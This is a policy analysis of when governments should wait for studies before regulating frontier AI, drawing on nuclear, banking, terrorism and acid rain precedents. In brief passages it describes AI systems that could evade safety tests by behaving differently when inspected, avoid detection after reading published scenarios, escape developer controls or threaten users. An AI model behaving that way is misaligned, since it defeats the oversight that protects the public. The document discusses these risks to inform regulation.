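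Under a stricter version of the principle, known as maximin, a regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins illustrates the consequences with a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious flaw that the trials missed. A regulator following maximin would keep the drug off the market. Maximin can't settle whether to adopt the testing rule, because a catastrophe is possible with or without the tests, so the worst outcome is the same.

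Cass Sunstein, the former head of OIRA, defends precaution within narrower limits. He rejects the general principle because both acting and not acting carry risks. A ban on AI research, for example, might prevent a disaster, but it might also prevent a cure. He accepts a form of maximin when the worst outcome is catastrophic, nobody can assign it a probability, and avoiding it would neither cost too much nor create a comparable danger. The testing rule fits these conditions fairly well at $40 million a year and arguably at $1 billion. A ban on frontier AI does not fit them, because it would sacrifice medical and economic benefits. However, tests would only make the worst outcome less likely, so officials applying Sunstein's conditions would still have to judge how well the tests work.

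In 2010, the law professor John McGinnis argued against restrictive regulation of AI. He expected AI to be so useful, including to armies, that rival countries would keep developing it regardless of what the United States did, and he doubted that any government could verify a worldwide halt. Restrictions, he argued, would therefore hold back the more scrupulous developers while others continued. He wanted the government to fund research on safe AI instead.

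McGinnis's argument is strong against a ban by one country but weaker against a test for every model sold in a large market. It also has the same gap as the case for testing, since he could not say how much risk a dollar of safety research would remove. Testing models and funding safety research are compatible, and better research might make the tests more accurate.

### Scenarios for underwriters

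Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to produce the missing numbers. They think AI poses a deeper problem than unknown probabilities, because many of the possible disasters have not yet occurred to anyone. An analyst who considers only past events leaves those out and underestimates the total. They would therefore have one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate, for each, how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. The expected yearly loss is

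λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

where λ is a scenario's expected number of occurrences per year and ξ its average loss. An agency would publish the total, commission another scenario and repeat the process for as long as each new round seemed worth its cost.

Having underwriters, rather than the scenario's writers, estimate its frequency is meant to control exaggeration. People who have spent weeks imagining a disaster tend to think it likely, whereas an underwriter who had no part in writing the scenario can give it a frequency close to zero. The writers also don't have to tone down their scenarios to appear sensible.

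Carpenter and colleagues model their method on the US government's terrorism insurance programme. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of explosive scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction, though no such attack had ever happened. The exercise was mainly about how much the insurers would lose, and it did not ask them how likely the attack was. The programme is therefore a precedent for estimating the losses from a catastrophe, but not for the harder task of estimating its probability.

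Unlike break-even analysis, the method could estimate the testing rule's effect. Underwriters would assess each scenario twice, with and without the tests. Suppose they thought that an AI-assisted attack killing 100,000 people had a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 without testing and 1 in 2,500 with it. Testing would then reduce the yearly chance by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $142 million a year. That covers the $40 million that developers would pay for the tests, but covering the full $1 billion would take about seven such scenarios that don't overlap.

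Carpenter and colleagues back the idea with a mathematical model in which an analyst who does not speculate always underestimates the expected loss. This result offers limited support because they measure the error against the underwriters' own estimates and assume that the underwriters' mistakes cancel out on average. Underwriters might all be wrong in the same direction, and nobody could correct them without a real catastrophe. The model also treats disasters as independent, although attackers who discover a new method are likely to use it repeatedly. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates cannot be checked against a real catastrophe and that attacks cluster, and they warn against adopting the most restrictive rule merely because somebody has written a horrifying scenario.

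Publishing scenarios of an AI catastrophe raises a problem specific to AI. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might read them and avoid the behaviour that people had prepared to detect. Terrorists could also learn from them. Some scenarios may therefore have to stay secret, but an agency could not easily defend a rule in public or in court with evidence it refused to show.

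## How have assessments of other rare disasters worked?

Regulators of nuclear power, banking and border security have all had to assess rules meant to prevent rare disasters. Nuclear regulators estimated the probability of a disaster with an engineering model, and bank regulators estimated it by counting past crises. US security agencies usually gave no probability and published break-even figures instead.

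### Filters on nuclear reactors

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The reactors had small containments, the steel and concrete structures meant to hold in radioactive material. When a core overheats, pressure rises quickly in a small containment, which can burst unless operators open a vent. In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owners of 31 American reactors with similar containments to install reliable vents. But opening a vent after the core has melted also releases radioactive material, so NRC staff studied whether to require filters as well.

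The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis*, a guide for the agency's analysts, sets out the calculation. Staff estimated that core damage would happen once in 50,000 years of a reactor's operation. Without venting or extra water, an accident would cause about $1.9 billion of economic damage within 50 miles, so the expected damage was

0.00002 × $1.91 billion ≈ $38,000 a year

A filtered vent that opened automatically would lower this to about $4,000. Staff valued the saving at $600,000 per reactor. Health benefits and avoided damage to the plant itself brought the total benefit to $1.3 million, or $1.6 million using a higher value the agency was considering for radiation exposure. The filter would cost $16.1 million.

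With the higher value, a filter would pay for itself only if accidents happened about ten times as often as staff thought, or once in 5,000 reactor-years. Staff tested a tenfold increase and got a small net benefit of $353,000 per reactor. But when they varied all the uncertain inputs together, the 95th percentile of the risk reduction was at most four times the central estimate, so if the model was sound, filters were very unlikely to be worth the money.

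Experience suggested a higher accident rate than the model did. By 2012 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and five large ones had melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, often enough to justify filters. The rate is crude, because American utilities never used Chernobyl's design and a single tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns. But leaving out Chernobyl and treating Fukushima as one event still gives one per 7,500 reactor-years, which is much closer to the break-even rate than to the staff's estimate.

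Staff recommended filters anyway in November 2012, in a paper numbered SECY-12-0157. They rated four options on eleven qualitative factors, using up to three arrows for each, and filters got the top rating on five. The most important factor was defence in depth, which means keeping several independent barriers in case one fails. Filters would also let operators vent early without fear of contaminating the area, which would reduce the risk of a hydrogen explosion. Other countries were already installing them. NRC staff counted 44 comparable reactors abroad in a briefing, of which 13 had working filters, and filters were committed for another 25.

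The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) independent advisory committee on reactor safety partly agreed. According to the NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter* (2012), the committee thought that cost-benefit analysis did not justify further measures, but it still wanted some to compensate for the weaknesses of the models. It preferred to let each plant choose how to reduce radioactive releases, with filters as one option.

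These are respectable arguments, but the arrows were a poor way to present them. Nobody had said how many arrows would outweigh a shortfall of more than $14 million per reactor, or whether an arrow for hydrogen control counted as much as one for foreign practice. The commissioners later told staff to seek detailed guidance on using such factors.

In March 2013 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to put off the decision on filters for at least a year, as National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters* (2013) reported. They did order stronger vents that would work during a meltdown, although these also failed the central cost-benefit test, by $1.1 million per reactor. In its announcement, the NRC gave staff a year to complete a technical evaluation of filtering and set March 2017 as the deadline for a final rule.

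After more than two years, Satorius (2015) told the commissioners in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* that staff no longer supported requiring filters. A more detailed model had roughly halved the estimated frequency of core damage from a long power failure. It also showed that pumping in water from outside would help in more kinds of accident than a filter would, including those in which radioactive material escapes without passing through the filter. The reactor owners already planned to add water as part of complying with the vent order.

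Staff had also settled on a different test, which compared the risk to an individual living near a plant with the agency's safety goals. In the accidents they modelled, nobody nearby died quickly from radiation, and the cancer risk was less than a tenth of the permitted level, so a filter could add very little by that standard. But Satorius acknowledged that filters did better when measured by the area of land that would become uninhabitable and the number of people who would need long-term protection. In one of the worst releases that staff modelled, about 720,000 people within 50 miles would need such protection, and the damage came to $85.5 billion. Neither figure counted under the safety goals. The model also left out sabotage and terrorism.

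Most other countries were requiring filters at most of their plants. According to Satorius, these countries seemed to think it was enough that filters would help in a severe accident. American staff multiplied that benefit by the low probability of such an accident, which made it very small.

In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to take no further regulatory action. They also rejected a staff proposal to turn the existing order on vents and water into a general rule. The chairman said the rule would make no practical difference to safety and that nobody expected to build another reactor of this type in the United States. The office of Senator Edward Markey, a long-standing supporter of filters, complained that the agency would not even ask for public comment on the question (Markey's office (2015)).

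The filter decision comes close to a case of a study substituting for a rule. The staff backed a filter proposal, the commissioners ordered a study instead, and no filter rule followed. But the study changed the staff's recommendation, for reasons the staff published. So although the commissioners had arguably overruled their experts on filters in 2013, they did not do so when they closed the matter in 2015.

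### Counting banking crises

Bank regulators had many more disasters to study. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, they proposed that banks hold more liquid assets and more capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards that national regulators put into law, estimated whether this would be worth the cost in *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010).

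Its analysts began by counting. One list of crises in the committee's member countries had 34 in 25 years, and a stricter one had 24. Dividing by the number of countries and years gave a yearly probability of between 3.6 and 5.2 percent, or one crisis per country every 20 to 25 years. They then collected academic estimates of how much output a crisis destroys, including losses in later years. The median was 63 percent of one year's output. Cutting the yearly probability of a crisis by one percentage point was therefore worth

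0.01 × 63% ≈ 0.6% of a year's output, every year

To estimate the cost, the analysts assumed that banks would pass all of it on to borrowers, which would reduce investment. Each additional percentage point of capital, relative to a bank's risk-weighted assets, would lower output by about 0.09 percent. Dividing that cost by the loss from a crisis gives how much the extra capital would have to reduce the probability of a crisis to be justified.

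| View of the damage | Loss per crisis, as a share of one year's output | Yearly gain from a one-point cut in probability | Cut needed to justify one more point of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy recovers fully | 19% | 0.19% | 0.47 points |
| Median of all comparable studies | 63% | 0.63% | 0.14 points |
| Some output is lost permanently | 158% | 1.58% | 0.06 points |

Even the largest of these cuts would only lower the annual probability of a crisis from about 4.5 percent to 4 percent. The case for more capital therefore did not depend on which estimate of crisis damage was right, although the estimates differed by a factor of eight.

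Past crises were a reasonable guide because banks in different countries fail in similar ways, through bad loans, thin capital and a loss of confidence that spreads. Analysts could therefore pool crises across countries and treat each one as a draw from roughly the same distribution. This approach has limits. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision noted that there were no banking crises between the end of the Second World War and the 1970s or later, a period when governments regulated finance very tightly. An analyst in 1970 would have counted no crises in the previous 25 years and might have concluded that capital rules had no benefit.

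The committee also couldn't determine by counting how much safer an extra percentage point of capital would make the banks, a step it called particularly difficult. Its analysts compared past crises with the capital that banks had held beforehand, and modelled the banking system as a portfolio of assets that could lose value together. Both methods suggested that extra capital makes crises substantially less likely, though the effect shrinks as capital grows. Raising capital from 7 to 8 percent reduced the likelihood of a crisis three times as much as raising it from 10 to 11. The analysts also tried to estimate whether capital makes crises milder, but they had only ten usable cases and left the result out.

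The committee concluded from the assessment that there was "considerable room to tighten" the requirements, but did not use it to pick a number. The assessment evidently did not delay the decision. It came out in August 2010, and in September the central bankers and supervisors who oversee the committee agreed to raise the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2 percent to 4.5 percent, with a further buffer of 2.5 percent. Regulators could have used the assessment to justify going further, because it found net benefits at considerably higher levels of capital, though changes in the definitions make the ratios hard to compare.

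### Break-even figures for terrorism

After the September 11 attacks, US security agencies issued many expensive rules and had to analyse them like any other regulation. They could estimate what an attack would cost, but they had no good way to estimate how likely one was or how much a rule would reduce that likelihood. Many of their analyses therefore gave only break-even figures, which show how much a rule would have to reduce the risk for its benefits to equal its costs.

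One such rule required people entering the United States by land from Canada, Mexico and other countries in the Western Hemisphere to carry a passport or similar document. The research organisation RAND developed a break-even method to assess the rule because the available data and methods were inadequate for estimating its benefits. In the version published in *Risk Analysis*, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette used an insurance industry model to estimate expected losses from terrorism in the United States at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule's benefits would equal its costs if it reduced those losses by 7 to 13 percent, which implies a cost of around $350 million a year. The rule would have to prevent 14 to 26 percent of losses if the true risk was half as large, and 3.5 to 6.6 percent if it was twice as large.

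The results don't show whether checking documents at land borders would prevent a tenth of all terrorism losses. There was reason to doubt it, since all nineteen September 11 hijackers had entered the country by air, with visas. But the calculation could hardly have stopped the rule, because Congress had ordered the government in 2004 to introduce such a requirement. The rule took effect at land borders in June 2009.

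Willis and LaTourrette compared the rule with an estimate of the total risk. An agency that instead uses single attack scenarios can make almost any rule look worthwhile by choosing a bad enough attack. To break even, a rule that costs $350 million a year has to prevent a $1 billion attack about every three years, but a $35 billion attack only once a century. If the attack is a nuclear explosion that costs $1 trillion, the rule has to prevent one only every 2,900 years, and no critic can show that it will fail to do that.

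A break-even figure is least useful when an agency publishes it without any evidence that the rule works. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) calculated break-even figures for four attack scenarios when it proposed tighter security on large private aircraft. Reviewers at the Mercatus Center gave the proposal four points out of five for dealing with uncertainty but none for empirical support, because it offered no evidence that earlier aircraft rules had worked. Private pilots and aircraft owners opposed the proposal, and the TSA never adopted it.

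The Mercatus Center made a harsher version of this complaint about the TSA's rule on airport body scanners, which the agency was already using when a court told it to ask for public comment. The Center wrote that the resulting analysis "reads like an attempt to justify the prior decision", and that the agency gave no estimate of how much the scanners lowered the probability of a successful attack.

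### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI is harder to assess than nuclear power or banking in every respect that made their assessments useful, and as a subject for assessment it most resembles terrorism.

| | Reactor accidents | Banking crises | Terrorism | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past events to count | A few | 24 to 34 in 25 years | Many small attacks, very few huge ones | None, though there are smaller incidents |
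| Model of how it happens | Detailed and partly tested | Several rough ones | Rough, and attackers adapt | Scenarios for some dangers |
| Agreement on severity | Moderate | Within a factor of eight | Depends on the attack imagined | Very little |
| Speed of change | Slow | Moderate | Fast | Very fast |

The Basel Committee's multiplication works for AI, but its first number, the probability of a catastrophe, can't be estimated by counting past cases. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety because the most capable models have existed for only months. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, are becoming numerous enough to count, and the reporting duties in California and the EU should produce better records of them. Those records could show whether the companies' controls are getting better or worse, but not how often a small failure turns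 into a catastrophe.

Nuclear disasters are rare, so engineers divide an accident into steps that they can study separately. In the 2012 analysis, the NRC traced 16 possible sequences after core damage. Staff put the chance that operators would fail to open a manual vent at 30 percent in most accidents, and the chance that an automatic one would stick at 1 in 1,000. They took some of these figures from data on equipment and human error and others from engineering judgement. AI researchers could do something similar for parts of the problem, such as by measuring how often safety tests detect a dangerous ability that somebody has deliberately trained into a model.

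This is probably the most useful lesson from the nuclear case, but it only partly applies to AI. An AI model, unlike a valve, might behave differently when it is being inspected, and people who want to misuse a model will look for whatever the tests miss. The safeguards against an AI accident may therefore fail together, which makes multiplying their separate failure probabilities misleading. This happened even with ordinary machinery at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the safety systems of several reactors at once.

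Disagreement about severity also matters more for AI. The Basel analysts could recommend more capital at every loss estimate in their range. The nuclear estimates varied about as much. The average loss per accident, calculated from the NRC's figures, was roughly $2 billion in the 2012 study and $11 billion in the 2015 study, which covered more types of plant. For AI, the loss from human extinction would be about 800,000 times the loss from a disaster that killed 10,000 people. An official who may choose any point in that range can justify nearly any rule, as the TSA could with its attack scenarios. Comparing an AI rule with an estimate of the total risk, as Willis and LaTourrette did for terrorism, would limit this freedom, but only if experts could roughly agree on the total.

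What staff counted as harm decided the outcome of the filter assessment, and the same could happen with AI. Staff looked mainly at individual health, so the evacuation of hundreds of thousands of people hardly affected the result. An AI assessment that counted only deaths would miss most of the harm from a cyberattack that shut down banks and power stations for weeks but killed few people.

The NRC could study filters for two years without its findings going out of date, because the reactors barely changed in that time. The 31 plants were decades old, and the commissioners expected no more of the same type. A study of frontier AI that took as long would describe models that developers had already replaced, possibly more than once. An order on vents was also in force during the NRC's study, and it protected the public against some of the accidents the filters were meant for. A government that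 studies an AI testing rule before imposing any duties on developers has no such protection during the study.

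## When is it worth waiting for a study before regulating AI?

A study is worth waiting for only if its findings could change the decision and the government would act on them. Decision theorists call the resulting improvement in the decision the value of information. If officials would adopt the same rule whatever a study found, the study has no value for that decision, and any harm during the wait has no offsetting benefit.

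### A worked example

Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a new kind of AI model is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody regulates it, it will cause $500 billion in losses, a tenth of them while a study is under way. A rule that prevents all further losses costs $40 billion, whenever the government adopts it, and the study is free.

Never regulating has an expected cost of 0.2 × 500 = 100, so regulating now for 40 is clearly better than that. But a government that waits for a conclusive study, and follows it, pays for the rule only if the danger is real. Its expected cost is

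0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 18

Waiting saves 22 because there is an 80 percent chance that the rule would have been unnecessary. If the study settles nothing and the government then adopts the rule anyway, it pays the full 40 on top of an expected early loss of 10. Or the study may give a clear warning that the government acts on only half the time, perhaps because the responsible minister has moved on. Then the expected cost is

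0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × (½ × 40 + ½ × 450) = 59

| Course of action | Expected loss during the study | Expected cost afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait for a conclusive study and follow it | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Wait, learn nothing, regulate anyway | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Wait for a conclusive study, act on a warning half the time | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| Never regulate | 10 | 90 | 100 |

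If the study is conclusive and the government follows it, waiting is better than regulating now as long as the expected loss during the study (here 10) is smaller than the chance that the rule is unnecessary times its cost (0.8 × 40 = 32). Waiting is worse if more than about a third of the harm would happen during the study, or if officials think the danger is more than 44 percent likely.

A study can be worth waiting for with only a 31 percent chance of settling the question, provided the government would regulate anyway after an inconclusive result. But waiting beats regulating now only if the government would act on a clear warning at least 73 percent of the time. Neither the British copyright study nor California's working group required the government to act on the findings, so supporters of a rule had to guess how likely it was to act. Two legislators who agree about the danger and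 trust the researchers equally can still disagree about waiting if one of them trusts the government less.

### What nobody can undo

The example assumes that the government can never withdraw the rule. The usual economic argument for delay rests on the same assumption, which is that someone facing a permanent commitment should wait to learn more before making it. Rules do become entrenched. Companies that have paid to comply may not want new competitors to avoid the expense, auditors come to depend on the work, and repeal requires a majority that may have other priorities.

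AI rules have so far been easier to undo than this argument implies. The EU and Colorado both postponed duties before they started, and President Trump revoked the order behind Biden's reporting requirement less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. If the government could drop the rule as soon as the study cleared the model, and a tenth of the rule's cost fell during the study, regulating and studying at the same time would cost 4 + 0.2 × 36 = 11.2. Waiting would cost 17.2 on the same assumption. But the government would have to drop an unnecessary rule about four times in five for the early rule to cost less than waiting.

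The example also assumes that a rule adopted after the study prevents all the remaining harm. This is plausible for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. It is much less plausible after a developer has published a model's parameters, since anyone may have kept a copy. If releases during the study made half of the later losses unavoidable, waiting would cost 63 even if the study were conclusive and the government followed it. Waiting is no longer the better choice once releases make about a quarter of those losses unavoidable.

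Regulating and waiting can both cause irreversible harm, and neither harm always outweighs the other. Deaths that occur because a rule delayed a useful medical model are as irreversible as deaths from an attack. Still, the case for acting before the evidence is complete is strongest for the publication of model parameters, because a government that monitors the consequences can restrict future releases but cannot recall parameters that are already public.

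### How much AI changes during a study

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. Its researchers give a model tasks that they have also timed human experts on, then find the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a nine-month study, roughly what the British and Californian ones took, it would grow by a factor of

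2^(9 / 3.6) ≈ 5.7

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that its measure had increased about sixfold in the nine months since it was introduced. Over the longer run, the measure grew more slowly, doubling every six or seven months. The choice of trend matters a lot for long studies.

| Length of study | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
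| 9 months | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 102 times | 11 times |

A study's methods go out of date as well as its findings. METR warned in May 2026, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were no longer hard enough. A government that commissioned a two-year study of AI capabilities might have to replace its tests partway through.

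The trend seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put growth over nine months between about fivefold and sevenfold. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty.

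A sixfold increase in the time horizon does not mean a sixfold increase in risk. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have clear instructions and automatic scoring. On visual computer use, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. In the November update, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

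Sixfold increases in time horizon also don't always reflect the same amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so models could pass through that range without improving much. It rises more steadily above 30 minutes, so recent increases probably reflect more improvement than some earlier ones did.

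Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader objection using figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This is good evidence against using METR's numbers to forecast what office work models can do. It is weaker evidence about hacking, which is more like METR's tasks because an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

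A time horizon also doesn't measure whether anyone wants to misuse a model, whether its safeguards hold, or how much damage a failure would do. Risk could fall while horizons grow if developers' controls improved faster, and it could jump without any change in horizon if a developer published a model's parameters.

In the worked example, rapid progress strengthens the case for waiting if harm grows with capability, because most of the harm will come from later models and a smaller share will occur during a study that starts today. But rapid progress also makes the study more likely to be out of date when it appears, and therefore inconclusive. Officials can reduce this risk by choosing questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether companies follow their own safety plans or conceal failures from their customers. A list of the latest model's dangerous abilities would go out of date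 sooner.

### How much evidence to demand

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises it, governments cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little has its own risks. How bad the dilemma is depends on how fast AI progresses, which the experts decline to forecast. In a passage that the law firm Wiggin quotes, they consider it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. If it slows, researchers can catch up, and waiting looks much better than it would if AI began to speed up AI research.

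Other researchers have argued about where the burden of proof should lie. In 2024, seventeen of them called for science- and evidence-based AI policy and wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this standard can make the evidence harder to get.

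Casper and colleagues first argue that the available evidence is skewed. Developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and companies with a stake in regulation employ or fund many of them. A record without disasters can mislead too. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

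Their second argument is historical. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more research. Casper and colleagues print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047, and challenge readers to tell them apart. The two are strikingly similar, but that proves little, because people who are right to wait would use the same words. A better test is whether those asking for more evidence will name a finding that would change their minds.

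Casper and colleagues also accuse five of the seventeen authors of not disclosing ties to AI companies. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the affiliations were not named. Readers were entitled to know, but the omission does not refute the argument. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later helped lead the California group that recommended new duties for developers.

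Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction in their reply between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a release, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or document its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since those rules would supply the missing information.

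The two sides now agree more than they appear to. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the 2024 article in the journal Science, argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that governments should speed up research when experts disagree. Its authors include all three leaders of California's working group. Stanford HAI, the university institute where several of the authors work, adds that governments should help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain, but admits that this will be difficult.

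They still differ over what to do when no consensus emerges. A high standard of proof for costly rules makes sense if the harm from waiting is small or reversible. It would be a mistake in the worked example, where a 20 percent chance of danger is far from proof, but regulating now costs less than half as much as never regulating. The standard should depend on both the size of the loss and the cost of the rule, and "highly committal" describes only the cost of the rule.

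### Rules that supply the missing evidence

Incident reporting is the clearest example of a rule that gathers some of the evidence a study would. A developer is usually the first to learn that its model has helped a criminal or escaped a control, and has little reason to tell anyone. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may be used against them in court. An expert panel without legal powers can't easily overcome this incentive to stay quiet. A reporting duty makes each company disclose the same kinds of incident in the same form, so officials can count them, compare developers and see whether the problem is getting worse.

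Voluntary access produces less public evidence, even when a company cooperates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside evaluators see confidential information about how far AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers could not check the reasoning. Casper and colleagues suggest giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version.

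Access to evidence does not guarantee an answer, though. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

A modest reporting rule can be worth having, even if it prevents no harm directly, because it can make a study worth waiting for. Suppose the study in the worked example has only a 30 percent chance of settling the question, and the government will regulate if it doesn't. Waiting then costs 40.4 on average, slightly more than regulating now. If a reporting duty that costs 2 raised that chance to 60 percent, the average total cost would fall to 32.8. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

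In February 2025, Casper and colleagues listed 15 rules or institutions that would produce evidence and checked seven jurisdictions for them. Only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents, although Brazil had proposed one. California and New York have since passed reporting duties of their own. The other items include registration, so that officials know how many models there are, and protection for whistleblowers, who can reveal what a company left out of its reports.

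Critics object that such duties are burdensome and may lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is true of registration and incident reports but less true of independent risk assessments, also on their list, which could become expensive if a developer had to delay a release to complete them. They also argue, convincingly, that if the evidence later persuades a legislature to go further, the system has worked as it should.

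Incident counts can also mislead, because a company that looks hard for failures will report more of them than a careless one, and a rising total may only mean that more people are using AI. The reporting duty produces evidence only about incidents that fit its definition, and California's definition generally excludes property damage unless a single incident causes more than $1 billion of it.

### Ten years of research on acid rain

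The United States waited much longer for a study of acid rain. By the late 1970s, lakes in the north-eastern states and Canada were turning acidic and losing their fish, and many scientists blamed sulphur from coal-fired power stations. According to a National Academies history, President Carter proposed a ten-year research programme in August 1979, and Congress authorised it in 1980. It became the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP).

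The federal acid rain study took the full ten years and cost about $500 million, according to Reason's *No Pap* (1990). More than a dozen federal agencies took part. The researchers found that industrial pollution caused most of the acidification of lakes and streams in the eastern United States, contrary to what the industries responsible had claimed. They also found that only 4 percent of the sampled lakes were acidic and that acid rain did not appear to harm crops.

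In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and let their owners trade permits. Sources disagree on whether Congress relied on the research. NAPAP (2010) told Congress that the work of the 1980s had "culminated in" the acid rain part of the law, and The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* presents the programme as a model of cooperation between science and government. Milton Russell, in *NAPAP*, judged the programme's influence on the legislation "virtually nil". He blamed researchers for assessing their findings inadequately and communicating them late, and politicians for wanting a law more than an explanation.

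The dates support Russell, at least on the final assessment. Bush had sent Congress his proposal in 1989. J. Laurence Kulp, the programme's former research director, was still describing the bills before Congress as a "crash effort" to halve power station emissions. His complaint about the speed suggests that the research had not settled the matter in favour of the law.

In *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*, Anthony Janetos, who worked on the programme at the Environmental Protection Agency, answers "both yes and no" to the question of whether the science mattered. Knowing how sulphur travels through the atmosphere made it possible to set specific targets and caps, but most of the technical detail played no significant part in the debate over the trading scheme.

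Part of the problem was that the agencies studied emissions and atmospheric chemistry first and left the effects on lakes and forests until later. By the mid-1980s, scientists largely agreed that acid deposition had acidified lakes, and few disputed where the sulphur came from. Policy officials wanted to know how many lakes were affected and whether the damage would get worse. But most of the money had already gone to atmospheric research, and ecological fieldwork takes longer, so it lagged behind the political debate. Janetos thinks the agencies should have studied the atmosphere and the ecological effects at the same time.

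The economic analysis had a similar gap. Analysts treated the mostly hypothetical risk of acidic water leaching metals from pipes as a major concern in their models because they could put a price on illness. They gave almost no economic value to damaged lakes and forests, although scientists had observed that harm and much of the public cared about it.

For most of the decade the programme looked like a substitute for a rule, and the Reagan administration cited the need for more research as a reason not to act. But politics probably delayed the law more than the study did. Members of Congress from coal states opposed controls, including Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who led the Senate Democrats until 1989. Without the programme, opponents would have had a weaker excuse for delay but still enough votes to block a law. Legislation moved soon after Byrd gave up that post and Bush, who wanted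 a law, replaced Reagan.

The wait looks worse in hindsight because, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*, the program cost a fraction of what was predicted and far exceeded its emissions goals. Lakes and forests recovered much more slowly than scientists had expected, and Janetos reports that many were still damaged years after emissions fell.

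## How could assessments be designed so that they do not block action?

Congress gave its acid rain researchers ten years and set no new limit on sulphur emissions while they worked. It could have ordered the same study with an action-forcing provision, a legal device that attaches consequences to inaction or makes it impossible. Such devices have a long record in American environmental and food law. There is much less evidence for other proposals, which would change what officials have to analyse or who checks their work.

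### Deadlines

A statute can set a deadline for an agency to issue a rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) found that a rule from a US agency took 511 days on average and that a deadline shortened this by about 100 days. Agencies met the deadline in only 27 percent of cases. Congress tends to set deadlines for its more important rules, which may be harder to write, so the comparison could understate how much deadlines speed up rulemaking. But the R Street Institute's *Study* of the years 1995 to 2014 also counted more than 1,400 missed deadlines and found that agencies met fewer than half.

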